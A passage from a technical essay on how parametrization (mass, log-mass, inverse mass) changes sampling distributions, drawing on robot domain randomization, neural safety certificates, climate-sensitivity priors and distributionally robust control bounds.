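Curtis and colleagues tested the fixed central value, the uniform distribution, and four methods that adjust the distribution during training. One of the four gradually widens a set of uniform intervals, one fits a bell curve, and one fits each parameter with its own beta distribution, a flexible curve on a bounded interval. The fourth, their own, uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into almost any shape.

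| Task | Central value | Uniform | Widening intervals | Bell curve | Beta | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| Ant | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Quadcopter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Quadruped | 8.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 27.5% |
| Humanoid | 0.1% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Gear insertion | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

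For the quadruped, uniform sampling did worse than no randomization at all, while for the humanoid it did far better.

Part of the flow's advantage may come from using mass rather than log-mass as the coordinate. The center of the quadcopter's mass range is 10 kg, but in log-mass it is 0.45 kg. A controller trained on the central value therefore learns to fly at 10 kg. The bell curve also starts at the center, and the widening intervals grow in steps of a tenth of the range, or 2 kg. Curtis and colleagues note that some earlier methods assume the center of the range is solvable, and that their tasks violate this assumption. In log-mass the assumption might have held, and the simpler methods might have scored better.

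The flow's own goal depends on the coordinate too. Curtis and colleagues adjust the density p to maximize the average reward plus α times the entropy of p, minus a penalty for changing p too quickly. The entropy term rewards spreading out, and α sets how much. Suppose the controller is fixed and earns a reward J(m) at mass m. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to p(m) to a constant, because the total probability must stay at one, gives

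J(m) − α ln p(m) = constant, and therefore p(m) ∝ exp(J(m)/α).

The penalty slows convergence to this distribution but doesn't change it. When α is large, p is nearly uniform, and when α is small, p concentrates on the masses with the highest reward.

If the program calculates entropy in log-mass instead, the solution gains a factor of 1/m. This is equivalent to adding −α ln m to the reward, which favors lighter machines. The added term differs by α ln 2000, or 7.6α, between 0.01 kg and 20 kg. Curtis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 2, so the difference could be as large as about 15, which is also the reward that counts as success in the quadcopter task. If the rewards enter the objective on their original scale, switching from mass to log-mass could affect the learned distribution about as much as the task itself does.

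The program also uses a less visible uniform distribution to estimate the average reward under p. It draws masses uniformly over the whole range and weights each one by the ratio of p to the uniform density. Curtis and colleagues do this to stop p from collapsing onto a small region. But only one uniform draw in 222 is below 0.1 kg, compared with three in ten if the program drew log-mass uniformly. If the quadcopter could fly only at such low masses, the program would rarely sample a mass that worked.

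Higher coverage did not always mean better results in bad cases. Curtis and colleagues also report the average of the lowest tenth of rewards, and uniform training beat the flow on this measure for the ant (362 against 198), the humanoid (657 against 377) and the quadruped (0.1 against −2.8). Coverage counts only how many environments pass a threshold, so a method can raise it while performing worse in the environments that fail.

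They also tested the methods on a real robot that had to push a gear onto a shaft. The flow's controller succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, the uniform one in 6, the three other learned ones in 5 each, and the one trained on a central value in 3. If the flow and uniform controllers were equally good, the flow controller would still lead by at least this much about 15% of the time.

The gear experiment also has little bearing on the choice between mass and log-mass. Its random parameters are the gear's sideways offsets and rotation in the gripper, which can be positive or negative, so they can't be sampled on a log scale. In the tasks with random masses, none of the six methods drew the masses log-uniformly, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference between methods would have come from switching between mass and log-mass.

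### Certificates that sample states

Some certification methods sample a machine's states, such as its position and speed, instead of simulator parameters. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, a "certificate" is a function h of the state whose properties prove that a controller is safe. h is never negative. It is at most 1 where the machine may start and at least some larger number B wherever the machine is unsafe. At every other state outside the goal, h must tend to fall as the machine moves.

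A quantity that starts at 1 or less and tends to fall is unlikely to climb to B. The machine therefore reaches its goal before an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/B, or 95% if B is 20. This probability comes from random disturbances in the machine's motion, and stating it doesn't require choosing a distribution over states. But the proof requires the conditions to hold at every relevant state, which is difficult to check because h is a neural network.

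The paper presents two ways to train such a network. The first divides the state space into cells and calculates bounds on h and its rate of change over each cell. Training continues until the bounds meet the conditions in every cell. This method uses no random draws, so its guarantee has no sampling distribution. However, the number of cells grows so quickly with dimension that the method is practical only up to about five dimensions.

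The second method draws states at random and works in at least ten dimensions. It guarantees, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except on a set "of small measure under the sampling distribution." Elsewhere the paper says that similar methods leave an exceptional region whose volume shrinks with more samples. The two descriptions agree only if the draws are uniform in the coordinates that define the volume.

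States, like parameters, can be described in different coordinates. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use the example of a small car on a race track, with a speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s. Suppose that a learned function violates its conditions only at speeds above 1.49 m/s. These states have probability 0.7% if speed is distributed uniformly. If the square of the speed, the natural coordinate for kinetic energy or braking distance, is distributed uniformly instead, they have probability 1.3%. A guarantee that the function violates its conditions with probability at most 1% would therefore be true under the first distribution but false under the second.

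The small probability is also harder to interpret here than in a test of whole runs. If an engineer samples masses, a violation probability of 1% means that the controller fails on 1% of the draws, but if she samples states, it means that the proof has a gap at 1% of them. A single run passes through many states and may spend much of its time in a small fraction of them. A race car at full throttle, for example, may spend most of its time above 1.49 m/s. A 95% guarantee therefore no longer follows without a further argument that the machine avoids the gap or that the gap is harmless, and lowering the guarantee to 94% doesn't fix this.

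Wang and colleagues compare many ways of finding such functions. For machines with few state variables and known equations, they recommend classical methods, some of which solve the equations numerically. For machines with many state variables, they prefer learning methods. One such method trains a neural network to satisfy a differential equation at sampled states, and they recommend it only if the engineer has "an effective sampling scheme."

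In this method, the samples instead determine where the network learns the equation accurately. An engineer can reasonably concentrate them near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a small error could change the verdict, even if the machine is rarely there. This distribution may be a poor choice for measuring how often the trained network is wrong, even if it is excellent for training.

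## What happened when climate scientists used uniform distributions for an unknown parameter?

Climate scientists have published results under two sampling distributions for the same unknown parameter, which robot learning papers rarely do. The choice of distribution changed published estimates of how far the Earth could warm.

The parameter is the equilibrium climate sensitivity S, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 1979, an expert panel led by Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Later researchers estimated probabilities for S from observations, and many found a more than 5% chance that it exceeds 6°C.

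### Sensitivity and its reciprocal

Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat that the Earth loses to space by about 3.7 watts per square meter. A warmer planet loses more heat, and the feedback parameter λ is the extra loss for each degree of warming. The temperature stops rising when the extra loss has made up for the reduction, so

S = 3.7/λ.

S and λ are therefore related in the same way as the cart's mass and 1/mass. Suppose a researcher knows only that S lies between 0.37 and 10°C, so λ also lies between 0.37 and 10. If S is uniform, it has a 42% chance of exceeding 6°C and a 6.5% chance of being below 1°C. If λ is uniform, those chances are 2.6% and 65%. By the change-of-variables formula, a uniform λ gives S a density proportional to 1/S², which strongly favors low sensitivities.

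### A different distribution for each forecast

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed how much this choice affects estimates from real data. In a simple model of the Earth's energy balance, they varied S and the rate at which heat mixes down into the ocean. They compared the model with observations of the twentieth-century warming caused by greenhouse gases and of the heat the climate system absorbed per degree of surface warming.

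With a uniform prior on S, the 5–95% range reached 11.6°C. For forecasts of warming during this century, the reported range for S was instead 1.4 to 4.1°C. *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (Lewis, 2014) describes an earlier version of the comparison, from a 2004 workshop. In that version, a uniform prior on the two observed quantities more than halved the upper limit, and a uniform prior on λ also gave a low upper limit.

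Frame and colleagues proposed to remove the arbitrariness by basing the prior on the purpose of the forecast. They recommended a prior that is uniform in the quantity being estimated. They argued that users of a study expect to learn what they could conclude about that quantity from the study if they had known nothing about it beforehand.

This recommendation has two advantages. It fixes the prior before anyone sees the result, so a researcher can't pick the coordinate that gives the answer she wants. With a uniform prior on S, the posterior is also proportional to the likelihood, so its graph shows how well each value of S fits the data. That matters if a high sensitivity combined with rapid ocean mixing fits the record almost as well as a moderate one. A prior uniform in λ would make high sensitivities improbable before any data were considered.

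But a graph of the likelihood would show the same fit without any prior. The uniform prior adds a probability for each part of the range, which is information that Stark says a range does not contain. Lewis also disputes the physical claim, arguing that high sensitivity with high heat uptake would have warmed the ocean more than is consistent with observations.

The recommendation influenced the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to Lewis, the report adopted uniform priors on S and restated a satellite-based estimate by Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory, who had in effect used a prior almost uniform in λ. The restatement used the same satellite data but raised the median from about 1.6 to 2.4°C and the 95% limit, which S has a 5% probability of exceeding, from about 3.5 to 14.2°C.

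### Extreme values before any data

James Annan and Julia Hargreaves objected that a uniform prior on S expresses strong and implausible beliefs. In a 2006 manuscript, *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, they pointed out that a uniform prior from 0 to 20°C, the range they attribute to Frame and colleagues, gives a 70% chance that S exceeds 6°C before anyone looks at the data. Ending the range at 10°C still gives a 40% chance. Few climate scientists thought such high values were that likely, even before modern observations.

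The upper limit of the range also affects the result after the data arrive. Forster and Gregory's estimate of λ is 2.3, with a standard error of 0.7. An infinite S corresponds to λ = 0, which is only 3.3 standard errors away, so its likelihood is about 1/220 of the highest value instead of zero. All very large sensitivities have almost this same likelihood, so each degree added to the top of the range adds almost the same amount of probability, and the total grows without limit.

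| Range of the uniform prior on S | Chance that S exceeds 6°C before the data | The same chance after the data | 95% limit after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10°C | 40% | 7% | 6.9°C |
| 0–20°C | 70% | 14% | 12°C |
| 0–50°C | 88% | 23% | 34°C |

Annan and Hargreaves then tried other priors on the same satellite data. A prior based on a survey of experts gave a 5–95% range of 1.2–3.6°C. A second prior, centered on 2.5°C, had deliberately exaggerated tails that gave S a 15% chance of exceeding 6°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 10°C. It widened the range only to 1.3–4.2°C. When they combined the satellite data with other published estimates, the 95% limit was no more than 4°C.

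The exaggerated prior did not exclude high sensitivities. When they applied it to imaginary data with a λ of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.1, the resulting range was 6.4 to 14.3°C. So the prior gave moderate answers for the real data because those data favored moderate values.

They also showed that Frame and colleagues' rule contradicts itself. Suppose an instrument measures X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A prior uniform in X gives a 2.3% chance that X exceeds 3, while a prior uniform in X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ exceeds 81, which is the same event. Anyone who accepted bets priced at both probabilities could be guaranteed to lose money, like the engineer with her two prices for the same cart. The contradiction can arise in climate reports because they estimate several related quantities, but a researcher who publishes only one forecast never faces it.

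In a 2007 blog post, *ipcc ar4 comments*, Annan recalls that Myles Allen and David Frame dismissed his first criticism, about prior belief in high sensitivity, as "just a rhetorical flourish". He adds that the IPCC report made essentially the same point.

Annan and Hargreaves concede that no prior represents complete ignorance. In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), Annan calls the long-tailed prior in their published article "fairly pathological". Its tail is so heavy that the expected economic loss can be infinite whatever the observations are. Curry (2011) quotes the concession in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* and draws the stronger conclusion that scientists know too little about S to justify a precise probability distribution. She suggests methods that give upper and lower bounds on probabilities instead.

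### Priors that nobody chose

Researchers can also use a prior without noticing. One common method never specifies a prior on S. It estimates S from the last ice age, when the Earth was about 5°C colder and its energy balance differed by about 9 watts per square meter. The researcher draws a temperature change and a change in energy balance from bell curves around these estimates, calculates S from the pair, and repeats.

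Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, worked out which prior would produce the same result. This prior is uniform in the temperature change, so it links high values of S to small energy changes. They doubt that anyone would choose such a prior deliberately, and admit that they unintentionally used the method themselves in 2006.

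They recalculated three kinds of estimate with explicit priors. One prior was a half-Cauchy distribution, with density proportional to 1/(1 + (S/5)²). This density falls slowly at high values and gives S a 50% chance of exceeding 5°C. If S has a half-Cauchy distribution, so does λ, but the researcher still has to choose the scale, which here is 5°C. The table gives the 5–95% range for S.

| Evidence | Uniform in S | Uniform in λ | Half-Cauchy |
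|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–4.2°C | 0.5–3.0°C | 1.0–3.8°C |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 1.2–6.3°C | 1.0–3.1°C | 1.1–5.0°C |
| Satellite measurements of radiation | 1.2–6.9°C | 1.1–3.2°C | 1.2–5.2°C |

For the two modern records, the prior hardly changes the lower limit but can double the upper one. The data rule out very low sensitivities because these correspond to large, easily distinguished values of λ, whereas high sensitivities lie close together near λ = 0 and are harder to distinguish.

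### Jeffreys's rule for the climate

Lewis argues that Jeffreys's rule avoids the choice between S and λ, because it gives the same distribution whichever parametrization is used. He applied it to Frame and colleagues' model and got a median of 2.4°C for S. Using a prior uniform in S and ocean mixing instead raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the 95% limit.

He also found that the original paper's calculation had in effect converted a distribution over the two observed quantities into one over S and ocean mixing without the required Jacobian factor. In their *Correction to: "Constraining climate forecasts"* (2014), Frame and colleagues acknowledged that they had calculated the likelihood wrongly and had misread the period of an ocean measurement. Correcting both errors raised the upper limit under a uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C. They maintained their central conclusion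 that the prior strongly affects the upper limit.

The Jeffreys prior is extremely uneven in this problem, with a density at an S of 5°C and a moderate rate of ocean mixing that is less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis replies that the prior reflects how strongly the observations respond to each parameter and isn't meant to describe anyone's beliefs. His best evidence is that it nearly reproduces the intervals from profile likelihood, a method that uses no prior. This is a good argument for using the prior to get intervals that contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, but a weaker one for using it to estimate the probability of extreme warming.

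Annan and Hargreaves object that the Jeffreys prior gives no probability to possibilities about which the observations provide no information, an approach they call "see no evil". If the observations barely distinguish a climate sensitivity of 8°C from one of 12°C, the prior gives both a low density, even though poor measurements are not evidence against high sensitivity. In *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity*, Andrew Gelman tells a reader that he sees no reason to expect this prior to suit any particular problem, because a prior is a model of the world and needs to be judged as one.

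The Jeffreys prior depends on the experiment, so when the posterior from one study serves as the prior for the next, starting with a different study can change the final answer. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the order makes no difference. In *Objective Bayesian parameter estimation* (2016), Lewis proposes combining all the likelihoods first and calculating a single prior for them together. Lewis and Grünwald did this with modern and ancient evidence in *Objectively combining AR5 instrumental period and paleoclimate climate sensitivity evidence* (2017). They got a 5–95% range of 1.1 to 4.05°C for climate sensitivity, almost identical to the result of a method without a prior.

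### How recent assessments choose

A large community assessment in 2020 used a prior uniform in λ for its main calculation and tested other priors separately. Marvel and Webb, who helped write that assessment, explain in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025) that this choice did not exclude an unstable climate in advance. In its next major report, the IPCC instead judged how well each kind of evidence supported the range of climate sensitivity, and had only medium confidence in the upper limit.

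Marvel and Webb now recommend asking several experts to state their priors and averaging the results, with more weight on priors that predicted the evidence well. In their example, two experts with different but broad priors end up agreeing closely. A third, who starts out almost certain that climate sensitivity is low, hardly changes her mind, but the weighting gives her little influence.

The choice of evidence matters as well as the choice of prior. Marvel and Webb used the same prior and model to calculate S from two published accounts of the last ice age, and got a range of 1.2 to 3.7°C from one and 2.6 to 4.7°C from the other.

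### Why more simulated runs don't have the same effect

With more data, the choice of uniform distribution would matter less. With the satellite data, the 95% limit on S is 6.9°C if S is uniform up to 10°C and 3.2°C if λ is uniform. If four times as much independent data halved the standard error without changing the estimate, the limits would be 2.3°C and 2.1°C. Extending the uniform range for S to 50°C would then make no noticeable difference.

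A prior uniform in S gives sensitivities of 2°C and 6°C equal density, while one uniform in λ favors 2°C by nine to one. The present data favor 2°C by about 15 to one, so a factor of nine from the prior matters a great deal. With four times the data, they would favor 2°C by about 46,000 to one. The priors would still differ by a factor of nine, but 6°C would be very improbable under both. More data can't make a value probable if the prior excludes it completely, and evidence with a persistent bias can lead people with different priors to the same wrong answer.

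More simulated runs don't bring the cart's certificates closer together in this way, because the results don't depend on what the real cart weighs. The violation probability remains 0.10% if the engineer draws mass uniformly, 2.07% if she draws log-mass uniformly, and 9.2% if she draws 1/mass uniformly.

Climate scientists face this problem too when they run a large climate model many times with different values of its uncertain parameters. In *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction*, de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth (2025) write that it is unclear how adequate the usual ad hoc ways of sampling those parameters are. Curry quotes an earlier paper by Stainforth and others, who saw no reason to expect the frequency of a result across such runs to match its real-world probability.

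Besides counting runs, Frame and colleagues compared each combination of parameters with observations of the Earth. An engineer can similarly measure the real cart and draw masses from the posterior, as Lefringhausen and colleagues do.

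## Which guarantees survive a change of coordinates, and what should a certificate state?

An engineer who has measured the real cart can convert her distribution from mass to log-mass without changing the failure probability. If she can't measure it, she can still look for statements that are true whichever coordinate she uses.

The simplest guarantee that survives a change of coordinates is that the controller never fails within a stated set. Masses from 0.1 to 10 kg describe the same carts as values of 1/mass from 0.1 to 10, so the choice of coordinate can't change whether the controller fails on any of them. Suppose the engineer lowers K from 22 to 19. The speed factor 1 − KT/m is then −0.9 at 0.1 kg and 0.98 at 10 kg. Because the factor rises steadily with mass, checking these two ends is enough to show that the cart is stable at every mass in the range. Without a physical argument like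 this, no finite number of runs can rule out a failure between the tested masses.

With several parameters, a change of coordinates may not preserve even the set of allowed values. A box, which gives each parameter its own range, remains a box if the engineer re-expresses each parameter separately, but not if she mixes them. The wheeled robot's mass is between 1 and 10 kg and its friction coefficient is between 0.2 and 0.8, so its friction force is between 2.0 and 78.5 N. A new box with these limits for mass and force includes a 10 kg robot with a force of 2 N, which means a friction coefficient of 0.02, far below the original minimum. A controller that never fails in the original box may well fail in the new one, because 58% of the new box's area consists of pairs whose friction coefficient is outside the original range.

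### Distances between distributions that don't depend on units

A guarantee can also cover every distribution within some distance of the one the engineer sampled from. Whether this guarantee survives a change of coordinates depends on how she measures that distance.

Let p be the sampled density and q another density. An f-divergence is the average, under p, of f(q/p), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(x) = |x − 1|/2 gives total variation. A change of coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio q/p, as in Jaynes's entropy formula, so the average stays the same. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this for every f-divergence. The largest density ratio is a maximum instead of an average, so it isn't an f-divergence, but it also stays the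 same because the factor cancels.

On the cart's mass range, the KL divergence of the log-uniform distribution from the uniform one is 0.77, and the total variation distance between them is 0.46. Both numbers are the same in kilograms, log-mass and 1/mass.

Invariance doesn't make a bound tight, however. The cart controller with K = 22 fails with probability 0.10% when mass is sampled uniformly. Suppose the engineer makes each set of distributions just large enough to include the log-uniform one, under which the controller fails with probability 2.07%. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 2.2% for the set defined by density ratio, 18% for KL divergence and 46% for total variation. Someone also has to choose the center of each set. A KL ball around the uniform distribution in mass contains the same distributions in every coordinate, but it is a different set from a ball around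 the log-uniform distribution.

### Distances measured in kilograms

Many recent control papers use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the modeler has to supply the distance between points used in this calculation.

For the cart, turning the log-uniform distribution into either of the other two moves all the probability in one direction, so the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two averages.

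| Distance measured in | Log-uniform to uniform in mass | Log-uniform to uniform in 1/mass |
|---|---|---|
| mass (kg) | 2.90 | 1.68 |
| log-mass | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 1/mass (per kg) | 1.68 | 2.90 |

A Wasserstein ball of radius 2 around the log-uniform distribution, with distance measured in kilograms, includes the distribution that is uniform in 1/mass and excludes the one that is uniform in mass. If distance is measured in 1/mass instead, a ball of radius 2 includes the distribution that is uniform in mass and excludes the one that is uniform in 1/mass. Of the three distributions, the one uniform in 1/mass gives this controller its highest failure probability, 9.2%, and only the first ball contains it.

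Sets defined by averages can also change, even when only the units do. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (Al Taha and Bitar, 2025) designs controllers for all noise distributions whose mean and covariance lie within norm balls around nominal values. If a push has a variance of 1 N² and a tilt has a variance of 1 square degree, a covariance ball of radius 0.5 in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) lets the variance of the tilt grow by up to half. In radians, the variance of the tilt is about 0.0003, and the same radius lets it grow more than 1,600-fold. Shrinking the radius doesn't fix this, because it also tightens the limit on the push.

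*Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of $\mathcal{H}_2$ Synthesis* (2026) uses several of these sets for one control problem. Its KL ball around a bell-shaped distribution is the same in all coordinates, but its Frobenius ball depends on them. A third set contains all covariance matrices that are no larger than the nominal one in any direction. Changing units preserves this set, but switching to logarithms does not, since the variance of a mass doesn't determine the variance of its logarithm.

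### What a Wasserstein guarantee is good for

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, extend the scenario approach to a shifted distribution. They use sampled trajectories to estimate a region that a system will stay in, and they count a trajectory as safe only if it would remain inside after any disturbance of size up to R. If the violation probability by this stricter standard is at most ε, it is at most

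ε + μ/R

for every distribution within Wasserstein distance μ of the sampled one. The reason is that when probability moves by μ on average, at most a share μ/R of it can move farther than R. Pantazis and Chong tested the bound with 1,000 sampled trajectories and a slightly shifted distribution, and the observed violations stayed below it for all three shapes of region they tried.

Switching from kilograms to grams multiplies both μ and R by 1,000 and doesn't change the bound. Taking a logarithm, however, stretches different parts of the range by different amounts, so it changes which disturbances count as small. The cart's engineer also can't rely on the bound if she chose the wrong coordinate. To cover the log-uniform distribution from uniform draws, she would need μ = 2.90 kg, and keeping the extra term at 1% would require R = 290 kg.

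The Wasserstein bound handles small physical displacements much better than a bound based on KL divergence. If every cart weighs 1.001 kg instead of exactly 1 kg, the Wasserstein distance is one gram, while the KL divergence is infinite because the two distributions have no mass value in common. An invariant distance cannot reflect how close 1 kg and 1.001 kg are, because closeness depends on a scale.

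The dependence on coordinates can help when the guarantee is about average performance. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) bounds the rise in a controller's average loss by Lρ, where ρ is the Wasserstein distance between the two parameter distributions and L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the parameter. Suppose the loss is 0.22/m, the size of the cart's speed correction relative to its speed. Moving from the uniform to the log-uniform distribution raises the average loss from 0.10 to 0.47. When the coordinate is mass in kilograms, L is 22 and ρ is 2.90, so the bound allows a rise of 64. When it is 1/mass, L is 0.22 and ρ is 1.68, so the bound is 0.37, which equals the true rise. Both bounds are correct, so an engineer who knows ρ in each coordinate can use the smaller one.

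Usually she doesn't know ρ. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists three ways to set the radius: prior knowledge, additional validation data, or treating it as an adjustable setting. Someone who guesses a radius of "about 2" also has to give the unit, kilograms, and defend the choice of scale as well as the number. Some such assumption seems unavoidable. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which concerns energy storage in parked electric vehicles, states that provable guarantees are extremely difficult without some connection between the sampled distribution and the real one.

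### Reweighting finished runs

An engineer who has already sampled uniformly in mass can estimate the failure probability for uniform sampling in another coordinate without new runs. She weights each run by the ratio of the new density to the old one at its mass, then divides the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all runs. For the log-uniform distribution, the weight is 2.15/m, with m in kilograms, so a failure at 0.105 kg has a weight of about 20 and one at 9 kg has a weight of about a quarter.

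Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, a standard measure equal to the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Uniform runs keep about 22% of their effective sample size when reweighted for log-mass and 3% for 1/mass, so 684 runs are equivalent to about 148 and 20 equally weighted runs. Log-uniform runs keep 43% for each of the other two coordinates. If she expects someone to ask for another coordinate later, this is a practical reason to sample uniformly in log-mass from the start.

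With 684 uniform runs, the reweighted estimate for the K = 22 controller is usually far from the true 2.07%. About half the time, no run fails and the estimate is zero. When exactly one run fails, the estimate is typically near 3%. With 10,000 runs, she can expect about ten failures and an estimate near 2.1%, with a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. The same number of log-uniform runs would give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

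The effective sample size is also a poor basis for a certificate. If 684 uniform runs are clean, the failure probability under the log-uniform distribution could still be as high as 24%, because reweighting the runs adds no information about light carts that were not simulated. Applying the usual formula to the 148 effective runs would give an upper bound of 9%, which is too low.

Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis for the Uncertainty Quantification*, reweight 1,000 runs of a nuclear reactor simulator because rerunning it for every new input distribution would take too much computation. They estimate a high percentile of the fuel-rod temperature, and stop altering the input distribution once fewer than ten of the simulated temperatures lie beyond the new estimate. They warn that the weights can become extremely large in some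 regions, making the confidence intervals extremely wide there. When a simulator takes little computation to run, they recommend drawing new samples instead.

### Drawing from several candidates at once

If the engineer hasn't run the tests yet, she can choose a sampling distribution that serves several coordinates together. Suppose she has K candidate distributions and, for each run, first picks one of them with equal probability and then draws the mass from it. The density of this mixture is the average of the K densities, so none of them is ever more than K times the mixture. It follows that

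V under any candidate ≤ K × (V under the mixture).

For the cart's three coordinates, a failure probability of at most 0.67% under the mixture guarantees at most 2% under each. With β at one in a million, certifying the 0.67% bound takes 2,066 runs without a failure, three times the usual number. The controller with K = 22 fails on 3.8% of draws from the mixture, so it has essentially no chance of passing this test, whereas it passed about half the time when the test sampled mass uniformly.

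Running a fixed batch of tests in each candidate coordinate works slightly better. The engineer runs 684 tests in each coordinate and issues the certificate only if all 2,052 pass. She doesn't have to divide β by three, because a controller whose failure rate exceeds 2% in any one coordinate would have to pass every test in that coordinate's batch, and the probability of that is at most β.

She can also optimize the distribution she draws from. Heinlein and colleagues choose it to minimize the largest density ratio. For a short list of candidates, the best choice is a density proportional to the highest candidate density at each point. For the cart, this means sampling uniformly in 1/mass below 0.47 kg, in log-mass from 0.47 to 2.15 kg, and in mass above 2.15 kg, with the pieces scaled so that the density is continuous. This reduces the largest ratio from 3 to 1.92.

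| Sampling distribution | Clean runs needed for 2% in all three coordinates |
|---|---|
| uniform in mass | 69,071 |
| uniform in log-mass | 3,207 |
| equal mixture of the three | 2,066 |
| 684 from each | 2,052 |
| highest of the three densities | 1,319 |

The guarantee also covers every mixture of the three candidate distributions, but someone still has to choose those candidates. It is of little use to a customer who believes instead that the cube of 1/mass is uniform.

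### Distributions from measurements and experts

The choice of coordinates does not affect the certificate if the engineer picks carts at random from the production line and simulates the controller at each cart's measured mass. Her certificate then applies to the fleet, as long as later carts come from the same process.

This takes many independent draws. The usual 2% certificate needs 684 carts, or 149 if she accepts a β of 5%. She doesn't have to know each cart exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues sample environments from an unknown distribution, such as the weather on different days, and observe each one only through a limited number of trajectories. They calculate a lower bound on the controller's performance in each environment and extend the scenario theorem to these bounds, with some loss of confidence. Similarly, an engineer with an inaccurate scale could count a cart as a failure if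 the controller fails at any mass within the scale's margin of error.

Simulators can still help when the evidence comes from real trials. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, imagine a gambler who bets against each possible value of the real failure rate. Before each real trial, a set of simulators determines the size of the bet, and only the real outcome decides whether it wins. If the proposed rate is correct, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. The certificate therefore excludes every rate for which the money reaches that level.

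A gambler who bets against a failure rate of ε and stakes everything on success multiplies the money by 1/(1 − ε) at each clean trial. If the rate is 2%, reaching a factor of 20 takes 149 clean trials, the same number as in the ordinary formula. The actual method stakes less on each trial so that one failure doesn't lose all the money.

Chen and Weng prove that the certificate is valid regardless of which simulators set the bets. An engineer who draws masses in an unsuitable coordinate gets a wider interval, but still a valid one. Their method narrowed the interval by about half on average compared with other methods, and by about a third when there were at most 30 trials. The certificate still covers only the conditions under which the real trials took place.

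Without measurements, the engineer can ask an expert. A question about an event, such as "what share of carts weigh less than 0.2 kg?", has the same answer in every coordinate, including mass and log-mass. Suppose the expert says 5%. The engineer still has to spread that 5% over masses from 0.1 to 0.2 kg, and the share below 0.11 kg is 0.50% if she spreads it uniformly in mass, 0.69% in log-mass and 0.91% in 1/mass. The expert's answer has reduced the disagreement between coordinates from a factor of 90 to less than 2, but it also has to be right. Ketema, Bousquet and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher-Rao distance between truncated distributions and robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification*, point out that distributions built from data and outside knowledge carry modeling errors, so they study the effects of small errors in such distributions.

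### Failure probabilities as intervals

The engineer could also avoid assuming how the 5% is distributed below 0.2 kg. If at most 5% of carts weigh less than 0.2 kg and the controller fails only below 0.11 kg, its failure probability is between 0 and 5%. That interval covers every distribution consistent with what the expert said, and it is the same in all coordinates. If she knows only the range of masses, the interval is 0 to 100%, which is correct but too wide to base a decision on.

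Intervals based on averages again depend on the coordinate. If the average mass is 2 kg, up to 81% of the carts could weigh less than 0.11 kg, with the rest at 10 kg. If the average of 1/mass is 0.5 per kilogram, which also suggests a typical cart of 2 kg, at most 4.4% could weigh less than 0.11 kg. Optimal uncertainty quantification, a method Gauchy and colleagues mention, replaces input distributions with constraints on moments such as averages, so anyone who uses it has to say which quantity they averaged.

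The main drawback of intervals is that they can leave the decision open. The cart's three uniform distributions and their mixtures give failure probabilities from 0.10% to 9.2%, a range that includes the 2% limit. A cautious engineer would reject the controller, and a less cautious one would look for more information about light carts. I don't think this is a defect, because reporting a single number would have hidden the disagreement between the distributions.

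Gauchy and colleagues start from one distribution and measure how much the result changes when that distribution is changed. They use the Fisher information from Jeffreys's rule, but apply it to the parameters of the mass distribution instead of to the mass itself. This gives a distance between distributions that reflects how easily they can be told apart from a sample. *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) cites a proof that, up to a scale factor, no other measure of this type is invariant. Gauchy and colleagues pick a distance δ, sample 100 distributions at that distance from the starting one, and report the highest and lowest results.

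For the cart, the family of distributions in which some power of the mass is uniform includes uniform mass, uniform 1/mass and, as a limit, uniform log-mass. Starting from uniform mass, a move of δ = 0.5 raises the failure probability from 0.10% to at most 0.52%. Weighing about sixteen carts would reveal a move of this size at two standard errors. The log-uniform distribution is farther away, at δ = 1.15. All these figures stay the same if the engineer works in 1/mass instead of mass.

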